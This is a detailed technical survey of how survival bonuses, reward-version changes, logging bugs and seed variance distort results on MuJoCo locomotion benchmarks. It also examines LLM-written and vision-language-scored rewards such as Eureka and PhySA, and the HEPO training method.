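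CQL (conservative Q-learning), a widely used offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2d data with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. This drop may not reflect strong sensitivity to the reward, because CQL scored only 2.1 in the same check, which kept the true reward but deleted the falls.

The true reward also had some influence through tuning. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which a user with only a wrong reward could not do. They did not tune the decision transformer, one of the five algorithms, and it scored about 76 on the medium Walker2d data with each of the four rewards. The similar scores are less surprising, though, because the decision transformer doesn't explicitly maximize reward.

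### Which datasets can test a learned reward

These results are awkward for research on learning from preferences, in which people compare pairs of recorded movements and a model infers a reward from their choices. A common test of the model is to train a robot on the inferred reward and report its score. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked which datasets make this a fair test. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained with an algorithm called AWR (advantage-weighted regression). For each dataset they calculated

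degradation = (true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial) × 100%

where "true" is the score after training on the true reward, and the trivial scores are those from zero rewards, from average rewards and from a random policy. They counted negative values as 0 and chose 20% as the level at which a dataset becomes useful for testing learned rewards.

Degradation was 0% on four of the five Hopper datasets and 1.2% on the other. It was 86% and 87% on two maze datasets, in which a ball travels between random points. Of the five HalfCheetah datasets, only the one with random data reached 20%, and even the true reward produced a return of only 11 there. The cheetah averaged at most 0.61 m/s in that case, so the dataset isn't much of a test of running either.

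The study used only three seeds and no Walker2d data. AWR also often did poorly even with the true reward, scoring 572 on the expert Hopper data, and a constant reward can easily match a result that weak. The experiments by Li and colleagues are better evidence because their policies were stronger.

Shin and colleagues did explain why the choice of constant matters. AWR copies each recorded action with a weight of

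exp((R − V)/β)

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return expected from that state, and β is a setting. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR becomes behavioural cloning. If every reward is the same positive number, R is larger when the episode continues for longer, so AWR gives more weight to actions that kept the robot up. The average reward did better than zero on all five Hopper datasets, for example by 1,193 to 964 on the medium data. A hidden survival bonus would have this effect, whether the constant came from a dataset average, a stuck discriminator or a vision-language model that scored every image alike.

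A high Hopper or Walker2d score therefore does not show that a reward was learned well. On the medium Hopper data, training with all rewards set to zero reached 94, so a learned reward that reached 90 would look excellent only without that comparison. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

Later work has followed this advice. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most papers in their field had tested on D4RL, and built new datasets from the Control Suite and from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used their Meta-World data because agents cannot learn those tasks from random or constant rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables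 Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score from training with all rewards set to zero for every offline task.

Switching to Meta-World does not by itself remove the hint from episode length. Li and colleagues had also used its tasks, but they ended each episode on success, and their two most pessimistic algorithms, trained with wrong rewards, again generally matched or beat behavioural cloning. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, so episode length does not depend on success.

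### A possible benefit for safety

Li and colleagues also see a safety advantage in the survival instinct. If a dataset covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within those states, a pessimistic agent should stay safe even if its reward is wrong. They tested part of this idea on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every recorded step with a cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC kept its cost within the benchmark's limit on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6, but both far exceeded it on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task, which was trained on all the data and was given the limit, stayed within it on 7. The ATAC and PSPI agents trained on the tasks' real rewards, so the experiment shows that filtering can help but does not test safety under a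 wrong reward.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives some further support from a medical application. It trained a controller on patients' preferences and reversed a growing share of the labels. The controller's performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause and considers the result good for safety.

The same tendency can preserve bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent may pick up social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily remove them. If the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may fail to correct the agent.

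## One environment name, several reward functions

Two papers that report returns for Ant may have used different reward functions. The standard robots have gone through six numbered versions since 2016, and some changes were made without a new version number. Most of the reward changes alter an episode's return by less than 100 points, but differences between software libraries can alter it by thousands.

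### Six versions

The version number follows the robot's name, as in Ant-v4. According to Towers and colleagues, Gymnasium's convention is to raise this number whenever an environment's behaviour changes. The table is based on the Farama Foundation's version histories. Bindings are the code that lets a Python program control the simulator.

| Version | Year | Changes that could affect returns |
|---|---|---|
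| 0 | 2016 | first release |
| 1 | 2016 | step limit of 1,000, corrections to the configuration |
| 2 | 2018 | newer bindings |
| 3 | 2018 | adjustable reward weights |
| 4 | 2022 | new bindings from DeepMind, no contact cost for Humanoid or, by default, for Ant |
| 5 | 2024 | contact costs restored, survival bonus corrected |

The higher step limit in version 1 matters when reading very old results, because a Humanoid that stands still earns 5 points for every extra step.

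### Contact forces that read zero

In June 2019, GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of Ant's 111 observations were always zero. These are the contact forces, which should not all be zero when the robot is touching the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid. MuJoCo 2.0 had stopped computing the forces by default, so people who upgraded the simulator lost both the observations and the contact cost, though the environment's name stayed the same.

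The contact-force fault lasted for years. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1 and saw only zero contact values. With MuJoCo 1.5, a million steps produced values between −1 and 1.

The effect on Ant's reward is small, because a contact cost of at most 0.039 per step adds up to no more than 39 points per episode, or 0.65% of the 6,000-point threshold. The output that JamesKCS posted suggests a lower maximum, since only 54 of the readings ever differed from zero. If all 54 stayed at their limits throughout an episode, the cost would be 27 points.

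Losing the observations may matter more, because three quarters of the agent's inputs then carry no information. In the discussion of pratikac's report, one user argued that results from different MuJoCo versions can't be compared, but that comparing algorithms on the same version is still valid. Another worried that one algorithm might outperform another with MuJoCo 2.0 but do worse with 1.5. The limit on the contact cost doesn't rule this out, since some algorithms may make better use of the forces as inputs.

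### A flawed comparison in version 4

Version 4 made Ant's contact forces available again but left them out by default, both as observations and as a cost. According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.24.0 Release Notes*, the developers had found significantly worse performance with the forces included. The same warning appeared in Gym's documentation on Gym Library.

But the agents in that comparison had different rewards, because the contact cost was subtracted only for those with contact forces. Andreas Kallinteris, who later developed version 5, pointed this out in a bug report, available as Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*. Rodrigo de Lazcano, who had worked on version 4, agreed in December 2022 that the original justification was wrong and planned to run new experiments.

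The extra cost may not explain the whole result, though, because it can directly lower a full episode's return by only 39 points. If the gap was larger, the rest may have come from the 84 extra inputs slowing learning, the cost changing what the robots learned, or chance differences between seeds.

According to the release notes, versions 3 and 4 should also have the same training curves. For Ant, this is plausible if version 3 ran on a newer MuJoCo, because version 4 then only removed values that were already zero. De Lazcano and another maintainer thought a note in the documentation would be enough, without a version 5. But version 5 came out in October 2024, and its default Ant includes the contact forces in its observations and penalizes them in its reward.

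### Humanoid's missing contact cost

A bug in Humanoid-v4 made its contact cost zero at every step. The effect could be larger than for Ant because the simulator doesn't limit each of Humanoid's force readings to between −1 and 1.

The size of this cost depends on whether its cap of 10 applies before or after weighting, which the documentation leaves unclear. If the cap applies after weighting, a violent impact can subtract twice the survival bonus for that step. If it applies before, the cost can't exceed 0.005 points in a whole episode. The first reading is much more plausible, since a cost of at most 0.005 points would serve no purpose. The Farama Foundation also refers readers to GitHub issues on how restoring the cost affected performance, and such a small change would be unlikely to need them.

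Under that interpretation, a single force reading that stayed at 400 would subtract 0.08 points per step, or 80 per episode. An impact with a reading of 2,000 would subtract 2 points, and reaching the cap would take a reading of almost 4,500. The actual penalty depends on the gait and on how many body parts are under load, so these figures only give a sense of scale. A return from Humanoid-v4 is probably tens or perhaps hundreds of points higher than it would be in version 5. A robot that stays up earns 5,000 or more.

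### One bonus too many

Before version 5, Ant and Humanoid received the survival bonus even on steps when they were unhealthy. With the default settings, this error adds only one bonus per fall, which is 1 point for Ant and 5 for Humanoid, because the older code copied in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020) ends the episode at the first unhealthy step. The error adds nothing in an episode that reaches the step limit.

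The correction also slightly increased the reward an agent loses by falling. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays up indefinitely collects discounted bonuses worth 100b, where b is the bonus per step. An agent whose next action makes it fall collects b in the old versions and nothing in version 5, so the loss rises from 99b to 100b, or about 1%.

Early in training the difference is larger. If the agent can expect only ten more bonuses, the loss rises by 12%, from about 8.6b to 9.6b. This may be why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the correction. In its announcement, the Foundation gives no figure for this change. The only speed-up it quantifies there is 5–7% for training Ant, Humanoid and a related task with PPO, which appears to come from removing observations that were always zero.

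### Errors in the log

Some errors did not change the return but affected the reward components that the software records separately. In Ant, the control cost entry sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

A researcher who used this entry to recover Ant's speed could be far off. For example, the robot might lose 500 points to control cost over a full episode while the log shows only a contact cost of at most 39 points. Adding back the logged cost instead of the true total would then underestimate the average speed by 0.5 m/s. In some environments, the control cost entry also left out the weight.

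The logged position had a smaller error. It was one simulator tick behind, which is 5 cm for an Ant running at 5 m/s. This barely changes the average speed over an episode, because the start and end positions lag by the same amount of time.

### Changes to the robots' bodies

In October 2021, Gym 0.21 slightly changed the Humanoid's body but kept the names Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3. The Farama Foundation now warns that training results from before and after this release are not comparable. Its *Gym Release Notes* for version 0.21 don't mention the change, although they announce a new version number for Pendulum after a minor correction to its physics.

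The reward formula stayed the same, so its weights can't be used to estimate the effect of changing the body. Estimating that effect would require training on both bodies, with enough seeds to distinguish their results.

A similar change was handled better in version 5. Walker2d's right foot had a friction setting of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9, and version 5 uses 1.9 for both. This could well change the gait and the return, but readers can at least tell from the version number that something changed.

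As of April 2026, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list no MuJoCo version after 5. In June 2025, the maintainers moved versions 2 and 3 to a companion library, Gymnasium-Robotics, where they are still available for people who can't upgrade. Papers from 2025 and 2026 can therefore use any version from 2 to 5, so the number in the environment's name is worth checking even in recent work.

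### The same robot in other libraries

The survival bonus varies much more between libraries than between versions of Gym. The table shows the bonus per step.

| Robot | rllab | Gym and Gymnasium | PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walker | none | 1 | 1 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |

Before costs, a Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 200 points in rllab, 5,000 in Gym and 2,000 in PyBullet. A return of 6,000 over the same number of steps means an average speed of about 0.8 m/s in Gym but 5.8 m/s in rllab.

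*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) plots separate results for SAC on Gym's Humanoid and rllab's. A reader who compares a later Gym score with the rllab curve would be comparing scores that include very different survival bonuses.

Returns in Gym and PyBullet aren't comparable even when the survival bonuses are equal, because the libraries use different time steps. The Gym walker environment runs 125 steps per simulated second, and the PyBullet one runs 60. Both give about 1 point per step for each metre per second of speed, so walking 10 metres earns 1,250 points in Gym and about 600 in PyBullet, before costs.

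Libraries that copy Gym's environments add further differences. EnvPool, which runs many copies of an environment at once, still accepts the old names ending in v2 and v3, but according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, its code follows versions 4 and 5 and runs on MuJoCo 3.6.0. *Mujoco (gym)* lists 27 observations for Ant-v5, compared with Gymnasium's 105, and gives Hopper's reward threshold as 6,000 instead of 3,800. Reaching 6,000 would require an average speed of 5 m/s over a full episode, compared with 2.8 m/s for 3,800.

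MushroomRL, another reinforcement learning library, describes its Ant as the robot from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, as implemented in Gymnasium. Its survival bonus is 1 point, as in Gymnasium, whereas the paper's is 0.05. In *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, the contact cost is off by default, and switching it on penalizes only contact between the torso and the floor. The code gives the survival bonus only if termination is on, so a user who turns termination off to let the robot get up again also loses the bonus.

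Returns can also change between versions of a simulator. LabChameleon, in *Inconsistency in solved return for Humanoid environment*, reported Humanoid returns of 12,100 to 12,400 in Google's Brax simulator. An earlier comparison between Brax and MuJoCo had shown returns of 6,000 to 8,000. A developer replied that Brax had changed considerably since then and that the team had no current figure for a solved Humanoid. Longer training could also explain some of the increase.

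### Seeds, code and rewards

Returns also vary when the reward stays the same. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained TRPO (from *Trust Region Policy Optimization*) and DDPG on Gym's Hopper and HalfCheetah. They varied settings such as neural network size, and also repeated runs changing only the random seed. The choice of seeds alone could produce clearly different average learning curves.

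Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) extended this work to more algorithms and robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. In one test they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough to give a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that two algorithms differ. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and never terminates, so neither can explain the difference.

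They also compared several public implementations of TRPO and of DDPG, and found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm. In another experiment they multiplied DDPG's rewards by a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but it had a large effect on learning that varied between robots. A change in reward scale can therefore look like a change in the quality of the algorithm.

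In one of their examples, a Swimmer, a jointed robot that moves through a fluid, earned a respectable return by curling up and flailing. Its reward, like HalfCheetah's, is forward speed minus a small control cost, with no survival bonus or posture term.

The results of Pagliuca and colleagues give a rough idea of how reward changes compare with variation between seeds. Their ten runs of an evolution strategy on the MuJoCo Humanoid had a standard deviation of about 1,400 points. With that much variation, the difference between the averages of two groups of five runs has a standard deviation of

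1,400 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 885 points

even if nothing but the seeds differs.

| Source of the difference | Points per 1,000-step episode |
|---|---|
| Ant with or without contact cost | at most 39 |
| Humanoid with or without contact cost, one steady reading of 400 | 80 |
| Humanoid, two groups of five seeds | about 885 (standard deviation) |
| Humanoid standing still, Gym or rllab | 4,800 |

Variation between seeds would usually hide the differences between Gym versions, but a single run would be enough to show the difference between Gym and rllab. Other algorithms may vary less across seeds than this evolution strategy, but the gap between 80 and 885 is wide enough that they could vary much less without changing this conclusion.

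Researchers can measure the direct effect of a reward change without extra training by recording a trained robot's episodes and scoring the same movements with both formulas. Seeds and code then cannot contribute to the difference. Testing whether the change also affects learning takes much more computation. With a standard deviation of 1,400, researchers would need about 2,450 training runs per version for a difference of 80 points to be twice its standard error.

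## Humanoid-v5 in 2026: legs that move and a body that does not

Language models can now write reward code for robots, and their rewards can fail in the same ways as rewards that people write. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, trained Humanoid-v5 with a reward from Eureka, an automatic reward designer. The robots kept their legs moving but went nowhere, and Eureka still had the highest average return of the four methods in the comparison. (The energy experiments on the A1 robot came from a different group, whose first author is also named Fu.)

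### How Eureka chooses a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to automate the trial and error of reward design. The model receives a description of the task and the code that defines the robot's observations, but no existing reward. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one.
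3. A separate fitness score, which the language model did not write, measures how well each policy performs the task.
4. The search keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. The language model sees how each component of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The fitness score for a running humanoid is forward progress, so a robot that stands still scores zero no matter how large a survival bonus the language model writes into the reward.

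One of the paper's examples shows why this separation matters. For a humanoid in the Isaac Gym simulator, the language model wrote

exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. The height barely changes while the robot is up, so the second term added about 3.3 at every step. In effect it was a survival bonus. The language model noticed in the training log that this term hardly varied, and changed the reward to

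exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5)

where ‖a‖ is the overall size of the motor commands. Under the first formula, standing still earns about 4.3 points per step and running at 4 m/s about 58. Under the second, standing earns at most 1.1 and running at 4 m/s at most 2.4. The revision made standing much more attractive relative to running, but the fitness score still rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The search could therefore tell that the robots were still running.

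Another weakness of the exponential is that it rewards rocking in place. A robot that rocks back and forth at 1 m/s gets an average of 1.54 from exp(v), compared with 1 for a robot at rest. Gym's forward reward is proportional to velocity, so rocking earns nothing because the forward and backward movements cancel.

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on Gym's Humanoid, again using forward velocity as the fitness score. Eureka's reward produced a score of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the standard reward, so the method can produce fast movement on this robot.

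### Stepping in place

Fu and colleagues got a very different result. They trained three seeds for 10 million steps and recorded 50 episodes from each. The robot ended an episode less than 3 mm from its starting point in the forward direction. Its torso was about 1.40 m high, which means it was standing. Its joints were moving quickly, with an average combined speed of about 19, similar to other policies in the paper. They conclude that the legs were oscillating in place while the robot collected its survival bonus.

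The robot stayed up for the full 1,000 steps in only 5 of the 150 episodes, all from one seed. The average episode length for each seed was between 215 and 437 steps, or 3.2 to 6.6 seconds. These robots were worse at staying up than the motionless ones that random search had produced on the same benchmark.

The position measurements may not show how far the robots moved. A Humanoid-v5 episode ends early only when the torso leaves the range from 1.0 to 2.0 m, so the 145 robots that fell cannot have had a torso height of 1.40 m when their episodes ended. That figure may be an average over the episode, or it may have been recorded after a reset. Gymnasium starts the robot at a height of 1.4 m, within a centimetre of the origin, and the training library that Fu and colleagues used can reset a simulation automatically when an episode ends. If they read the position after such a reset, it would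 show almost no movement for any policy. The paper doesn't settle this, so the returns are worth checking as separate evidence.

### The highest return for going nowhere

Fu and colleagues compared four methods after 2.6 million training steps, with three seeds and 50 episodes per seed. PPO trained on a hand-written task reward. Text2Reward and Eureka use a language model to write reward code. PhySA, their own method, adds a picture-based score and adjustable penalties for rough movement.

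The last column applies the speed formula to Humanoid-v5's default reward. It assumes that every episode ended in a fall, allows for any control cost up to the maximum, and ignores the contact cost.

| Method | Return | Steps per episode | Return per step | Implied average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 879.2 | 186.2 | 4.72 | −0.20 to 0.02 m/s |
| PPO | 667.2 | 126.9 | 5.26 | 0.24 to 0.46 m/s |
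| Text2Reward | 625.9 | 116.4 | 5.38 | 0.34 to 0.55 m/s |
| PhySA | 322.4 | 73.7 | 4.37 | −0.45 to −0.23 m/s |

Eureka's return is 2.7 times PhySA's, and survival time accounts for all of the difference. Eureka's episodes lasted 112.5 steps longer, which added about 562 points in survival bonuses, slightly more than the 557-point gap between the two returns.

PPO and Text2Reward both earned more than 5 points per step, which the survival bonus alone can't provide, so under the default reward they must have moved forward. They rank below Eureka because they fell sooner. Dividing the return by the episode length puts them ahead of Eureka, but PhySA stays last.

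PhySA's low score is hard to explain. It is about 0.36 points per step below Eureka's, a gap Fu and colleagues attribute to the higher control cost of real locomotion, along with a small forward reward. But a forward reward would narrow the gap, and the control cost cannot exceed 0.272 per step. Under the default reward, PhySA's robots must have moved backwards on average or lost at least 0.29 points per step to contact costs. If Eureka's robots also lost that much to contact costs, they could have averaged up to about 0.25 m/s. So Eureka's returns are consistent with a robot that stays put, but they don't prove that it did.

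These episodes are all very short, averaging about 1.1 seconds for PhySA's robots and 2.8 seconds for Eureka's. The comparison shows that a robot that goes nowhere can get a higher return than one that moves, but not that PhySA had learned to walk well.

### Which reward did what

"Reward" could mean three things here: the code Eureka wrote for training, the fitness score used to choose that code, or the return the paper reports. Fu and colleagues do not print the generated code or name the fitness score. They say the generated reward didn't penalize standing in place, so the policy kept collecting the survival bonus. This implies that the training reward included such a bonus, but doesn't show whether the language model wrote it or the benchmark supplied it.

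The formula behind the reported returns is also uncertain, because the paper describes two task rewards. One has the default forward reward and a bonus of 5, plus a penalty for deviating from a target height. The other replaces the forward reward with a term that peaks at 0.5 m/s. A height penalty could explain part of PhySA's low return, in which case the speeds in the table would be wrong.

The missing fitness score matters most. If the search scored rewards by forward progress, as in the original method, a reward that left the robot in place would have been selected only if every alternative was about as bad. If it used the default return, the survival bonus could easily have caused this reward to be selected. The two groups also used different training software, and Fu and colleagues ran Eureka themselves, so the failure of their run does not necessarily mean that Eureka fails as a method.

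Three seeds are a small sample, and they may all have used the same generated reward, since the paper treats writing the reward as something done once. If so, they show that this reward fails repeatedly but give little evidence of how often Eureka produces such rewards. The workshop paper's main result shows how misleading a single run can be. PhySA reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier system in one extended run, but by only 7.2% in a three-seed replication, a difference that was not statistically significant.

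### A picture score that acts as a survival bonus

PhySA creates a second survival bonus of its own. Every 200,000 training steps, the software sends a short video clip of the robot to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model rates the gait from 0 to 10. A running average A combines 80% of its previous value with 20% of the new rating, and the software then adds

0.5 × (A/10 − 0.5)

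to the reward at every step until the next rating.

If A is 6, the robot receives an extra 0.05 points per step whether it walks, hops or stands. At the episode lengths in the table, the same number applies for more than 1,000 consecutive episodes. The robot can't learn from it which movements earned the rating. As Fu and colleagues point out, it only changes the value of surviving, like a larger or smaller survival bonus. At most, it changes the bonus from 5 to 4.75 or 5.25.

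In practice the change was much smaller. They tested weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in place of 0.5, with 30 seeds each, and found no significant difference in return, episode length or smoothness. The average ratings were close to 4.8, so the added term was about −0.003 at the lower weight and −0.02 at the higher one. Both are probably too small to matter next to a bonus of 5.

Two other observations are harder to fit with this account. With the picture score alone, joint acceleration rose by 136% over eight seeds, and the paper doesn't explain how such a small constant could have that effect. In an early pilot with a weight of 0.8, the robot was still falling and got ratings near zero. Fu and colleagues say the policy ended up sitting because it was optimizing for these ratings. But ratings of zero would only have lowered the bonus from 5 to 4.6, and staying up would still have earned far more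 reward than sitting down, so something else may have caused the sitting.

A rating could guide the gait if it applied only to the steps in the rated clip, or if it depended on the robot's current state. Fu and colleagues suggest both as future work.

### Would other systems notice?

Fu and colleagues say that PhySA's monitoring detects this kind of failure within one training phase of 2.5 million steps. That seems optimistic, because the monitor tracks stability, energy use and episode reward, but not distance. A robot that learns to step in place for longer improves its episode reward, which may register as progress. Even when the monitor does react, it can only penalize certain motor commands more heavily or remove a penalty, and neither change directly rewards forward movement. The paper reports no test of the monitor on the Eureka policies.

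Other systems check the robot's behaviour before revising the reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA, which has a vision-language model split an instruction into subtasks such as walking to a package and pushing it. After training, the model receives images from each episode and the value of each reward component. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, explains what went wrong, and revises the reward.

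A robot that never left its starting point should fail the first subtask, and under RDA's instructions, later subtasks then also count as failed unless there is clear evidence otherwise. RDA would therefore probably detect stepping in place on a task that requires going somewhere. Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four HumanoidBench tasks that involve handling objects, but not on Humanoid-v5.

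On the HumanoidBench tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than Eureka, scoring 0.70 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its success rate was slightly lower. In the package task, Eureka's robot threw the package to its destination, while RDA's learned to push it as instructed. Another vision-language model gave the instruction-following scores, and it may miss some of the same errors that RDA does.

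*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several reward-writing systems and includes a small study in which two of its authors rated videos of robots. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks (0.26). The paper suggests that forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is poor. On low-scoring policies, a vision-language judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were, so such a judge may be able to detect a robot that goes nowhere. On high-scoring policies, the judge's average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people.

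The benchmark's own reward was no harder to exploit. The researchers wrote simple control programs that earned high rewards on these HumanoidBench tasks by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. Rocking can earn reward when the speed term has a lower limit, because the backward half of each swing can't cancel what the forward half earns.

A reward search can also go wrong if it selects candidates by the wrong metric. In the paper's MuJoCo tests, Eureka chose among candidate rewards by the benchmark's default return. For Hopper, that return includes the survival bonus, so a robot that stood still could outscore one that hopped and then fell. The final comparison used forward displacement, which would show that the robot had stood still, but the search might already have discarded the better reward by then.

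The paper also introduces ERA-U, which builds on RDA and gives the judge measurements of the robot's state as well as images. ERA-U ranked above RDA overall, although four other changes could have contributed. For a robot that steps in place, the distance between its first and last positions before the simulator resets would be enough to show that it had not travelled.

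## Measuring the task apart from the shaping terms

To find out whether a survival bonus helps a robot walk, researchers need a measure of walking that excludes the bonus. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, by Chi-Chang Lee, Zhang-Wei Hong and Pulkit Agrawal, builds this idea into a training algorithm called HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimization). HEPO learns from a benchmark's full reward while checking that the extra terms do not make the robot worse at the task.

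### A task reward inside the benchmark reward

Lee, Hong and Agrawal call the task reward J and the benchmark's usual training reward H, for heuristic. For Ant and Humanoid in the Isaac Gym simulator, J is only the robot's progress towards a destination. Humanoid's H contains the same progress term and several others:

- a survival bonus of 2 per step
- bonuses for keeping the torso upright and for facing the destination
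- costs for large motor commands, for electricity and for joints near their limits

If the robot falls, a fixed penalty replaces that step's reward. Ant's reward has a similar structure, with a survival bonus of 0.5.

The code calculates progress at each step as the change in a potential. These changes add up to the potential at the end of the episode minus the potential at the start, so a robot gains no net progress by rocking back and forth.

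HEPO searches for a policy π that maximizes

J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a second policy that learns from H alone. The extra terms may guide the robot, but it has to end up at least as good at the task as ordinary training would have made it.

A multiplier α, which starts at 0, enforces the constraint. The policy trains on

(1 + α)J(π) + H(π)

and after each round of data the program compares the two policies on J. If π is behind π_H, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If π is ahead, α falls, though never below 0. The program takes the median of its last eight estimates of the gap, because single estimates were too noisy to keep α stable.

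Because Humanoid's H already includes progress, the combined reward counts progress 2 + α times. The survival bonus is worth 2 units of progress under H alone, so it is worth 1 unit under J + H and half a unit when α is 2. In effect, HEPO shrinks the bonus and the other extra terms whenever they hold back progress.

Both policies train at the same time with PPO. Each collects half of the data and learns from all of it, so HEPO needs no more simulation than ordinary PPO, although it keeps two policies in memory.

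### Results on 29 tasks

Lee, Hong and Agrawal compared the methods on nine Isaac Gym tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, with five seeds each. They scored every policy on J, regardless of its training reward, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and a policy trained on H alone scored 1.

| Training reward | Result on the task reward J |
|---|---|
| J only | generally worse than training with the extra terms |
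| J + H, equal weights | slightly worse than H only |
| H only | the reference level |
| HEPO | the best overall, with a 62% chance of beating H only |

On average, a HEPO run has a 62% probability of beating a run with H alone. This advantage is modest but real, since the confidence interval stays above 50%.

It also provides little evidence about walking. Of the 29 tasks, 24 involve hands or arms, two involve flying robots, and only three involve legs (Ant, Humanoid and the four-legged robot ANYmal). The paper shows results for individual tasks only as learning curves, so readers can't get exact scores for Ant and Humanoid. The poor results of training on J alone may come mostly from the hand and arm tasks, where J is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Ant and Humanoid receive a progress reward at every step, which is much easier to learn from.

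Potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, did no better than J alone. This is weak evidence against such shaping in general, because the experiment used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. That reward depends on the motor commands as well as the robot's state, and the original guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state alone.

Removing the shaping terms does not always leave a sound measure, as the ANYmal task shows. Its J is minus the squared error in following a commanded speed and turning rate, so it is never positive. The episode ends if the robot's body or knees hit the ground. A robot with an average squared error of 0.2 scores −200 over 1,000 steps, while one that falls after 10 steps with an average squared error of 1 scores −10. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap but keeps the order. A pure task reward can therefore favour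 falling, for the same reason that control costs can without a survival bonus.

### Rewards from twelve students

HEPO also needs to work with badly designed rewards. Lee, Hong and Agrawal asked 12 graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. One group tested its rewards with HEPO and the other with PPO. Each student had a short time to watch videos of the trained robot and revise the reward. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all 12 final rewards.

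HEPO did significantly better on nine of them. On a scale where 1 is PPO's performance with the benchmark's own carefully tuned reward, HEPO scored 0.94 overall and PPO 0.44. Both scores average only the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of extreme results. Two of the students had given the distance term the wrong sign, so their functions rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

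HEPO could recover from such mistakes because, unlike PPO, it also had access to the true success signal. The quality of the heuristic still mattered, as HEPO's average scores across the 12 rewards had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's. The experiment covers one task and no legged robot, but it does show the value of measuring the task separately, since a program given only the sum of the terms cannot detect that one of them is working against the goal.

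### Reading the parts of a return

Most researchers can separate the terms without a new algorithm, because version 5 of the standard robot environments logs each one, along with the robot's position. It also fixes the worst logging bugs of earlier versions. For Humanoid, the total forward reward converts directly into distance. The robot earns 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed, and each step lasts 0.015 seconds, so each metre forward is worth 1.25/0.015, or about 83 points.

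The Farama Foundation renamed some of Humanoid's log entries in version 5, so old analysis code may look up names that no longer exist. The log also includes the distance from the origin, which is less suitable than the forward position because walking sideways also increases it.

Separate totals for each reward term can reveal problems that their sum hides. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) reports that as designers add objectives, PPO tends to settle on behaviour that satisfies only one of them. Its alternative, GCR-PPO, improved results by an average of 4.6% on 13 tasks in Isaac Lab, with larger gains where the terms conflicted more. But separate totals don't show how the robot moves. A Humanoid that hops on one leg and one that runs may have similar totals for every term.

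### Where a vector reward puts the bonus

MO-Gymnasium, a companion library, returns the reward as a list of numbers instead of a sum. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024), its environments have no preset weights, so users can choose their own compromise between objectives. The notes give the example of HalfCheetah, which has one number for speed and one for control cost. Since HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, this separates the task from the only shaping term.

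For robots that do have a bonus, the documentation is harder to interpret. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* page lists two components, forward velocity and control cost, and says that weights of 1.25 and 0.1 recover the original Humanoid-v5 reward. If the components are as described, those weights can't recover it, because a robot standing still with its motors off would earn 0 points per step instead of 5. The *MO-Hopper* page doesn't mention the bonus either. It lists forward velocity, jump height and control cost, with weights that supposedly recover the original reward.

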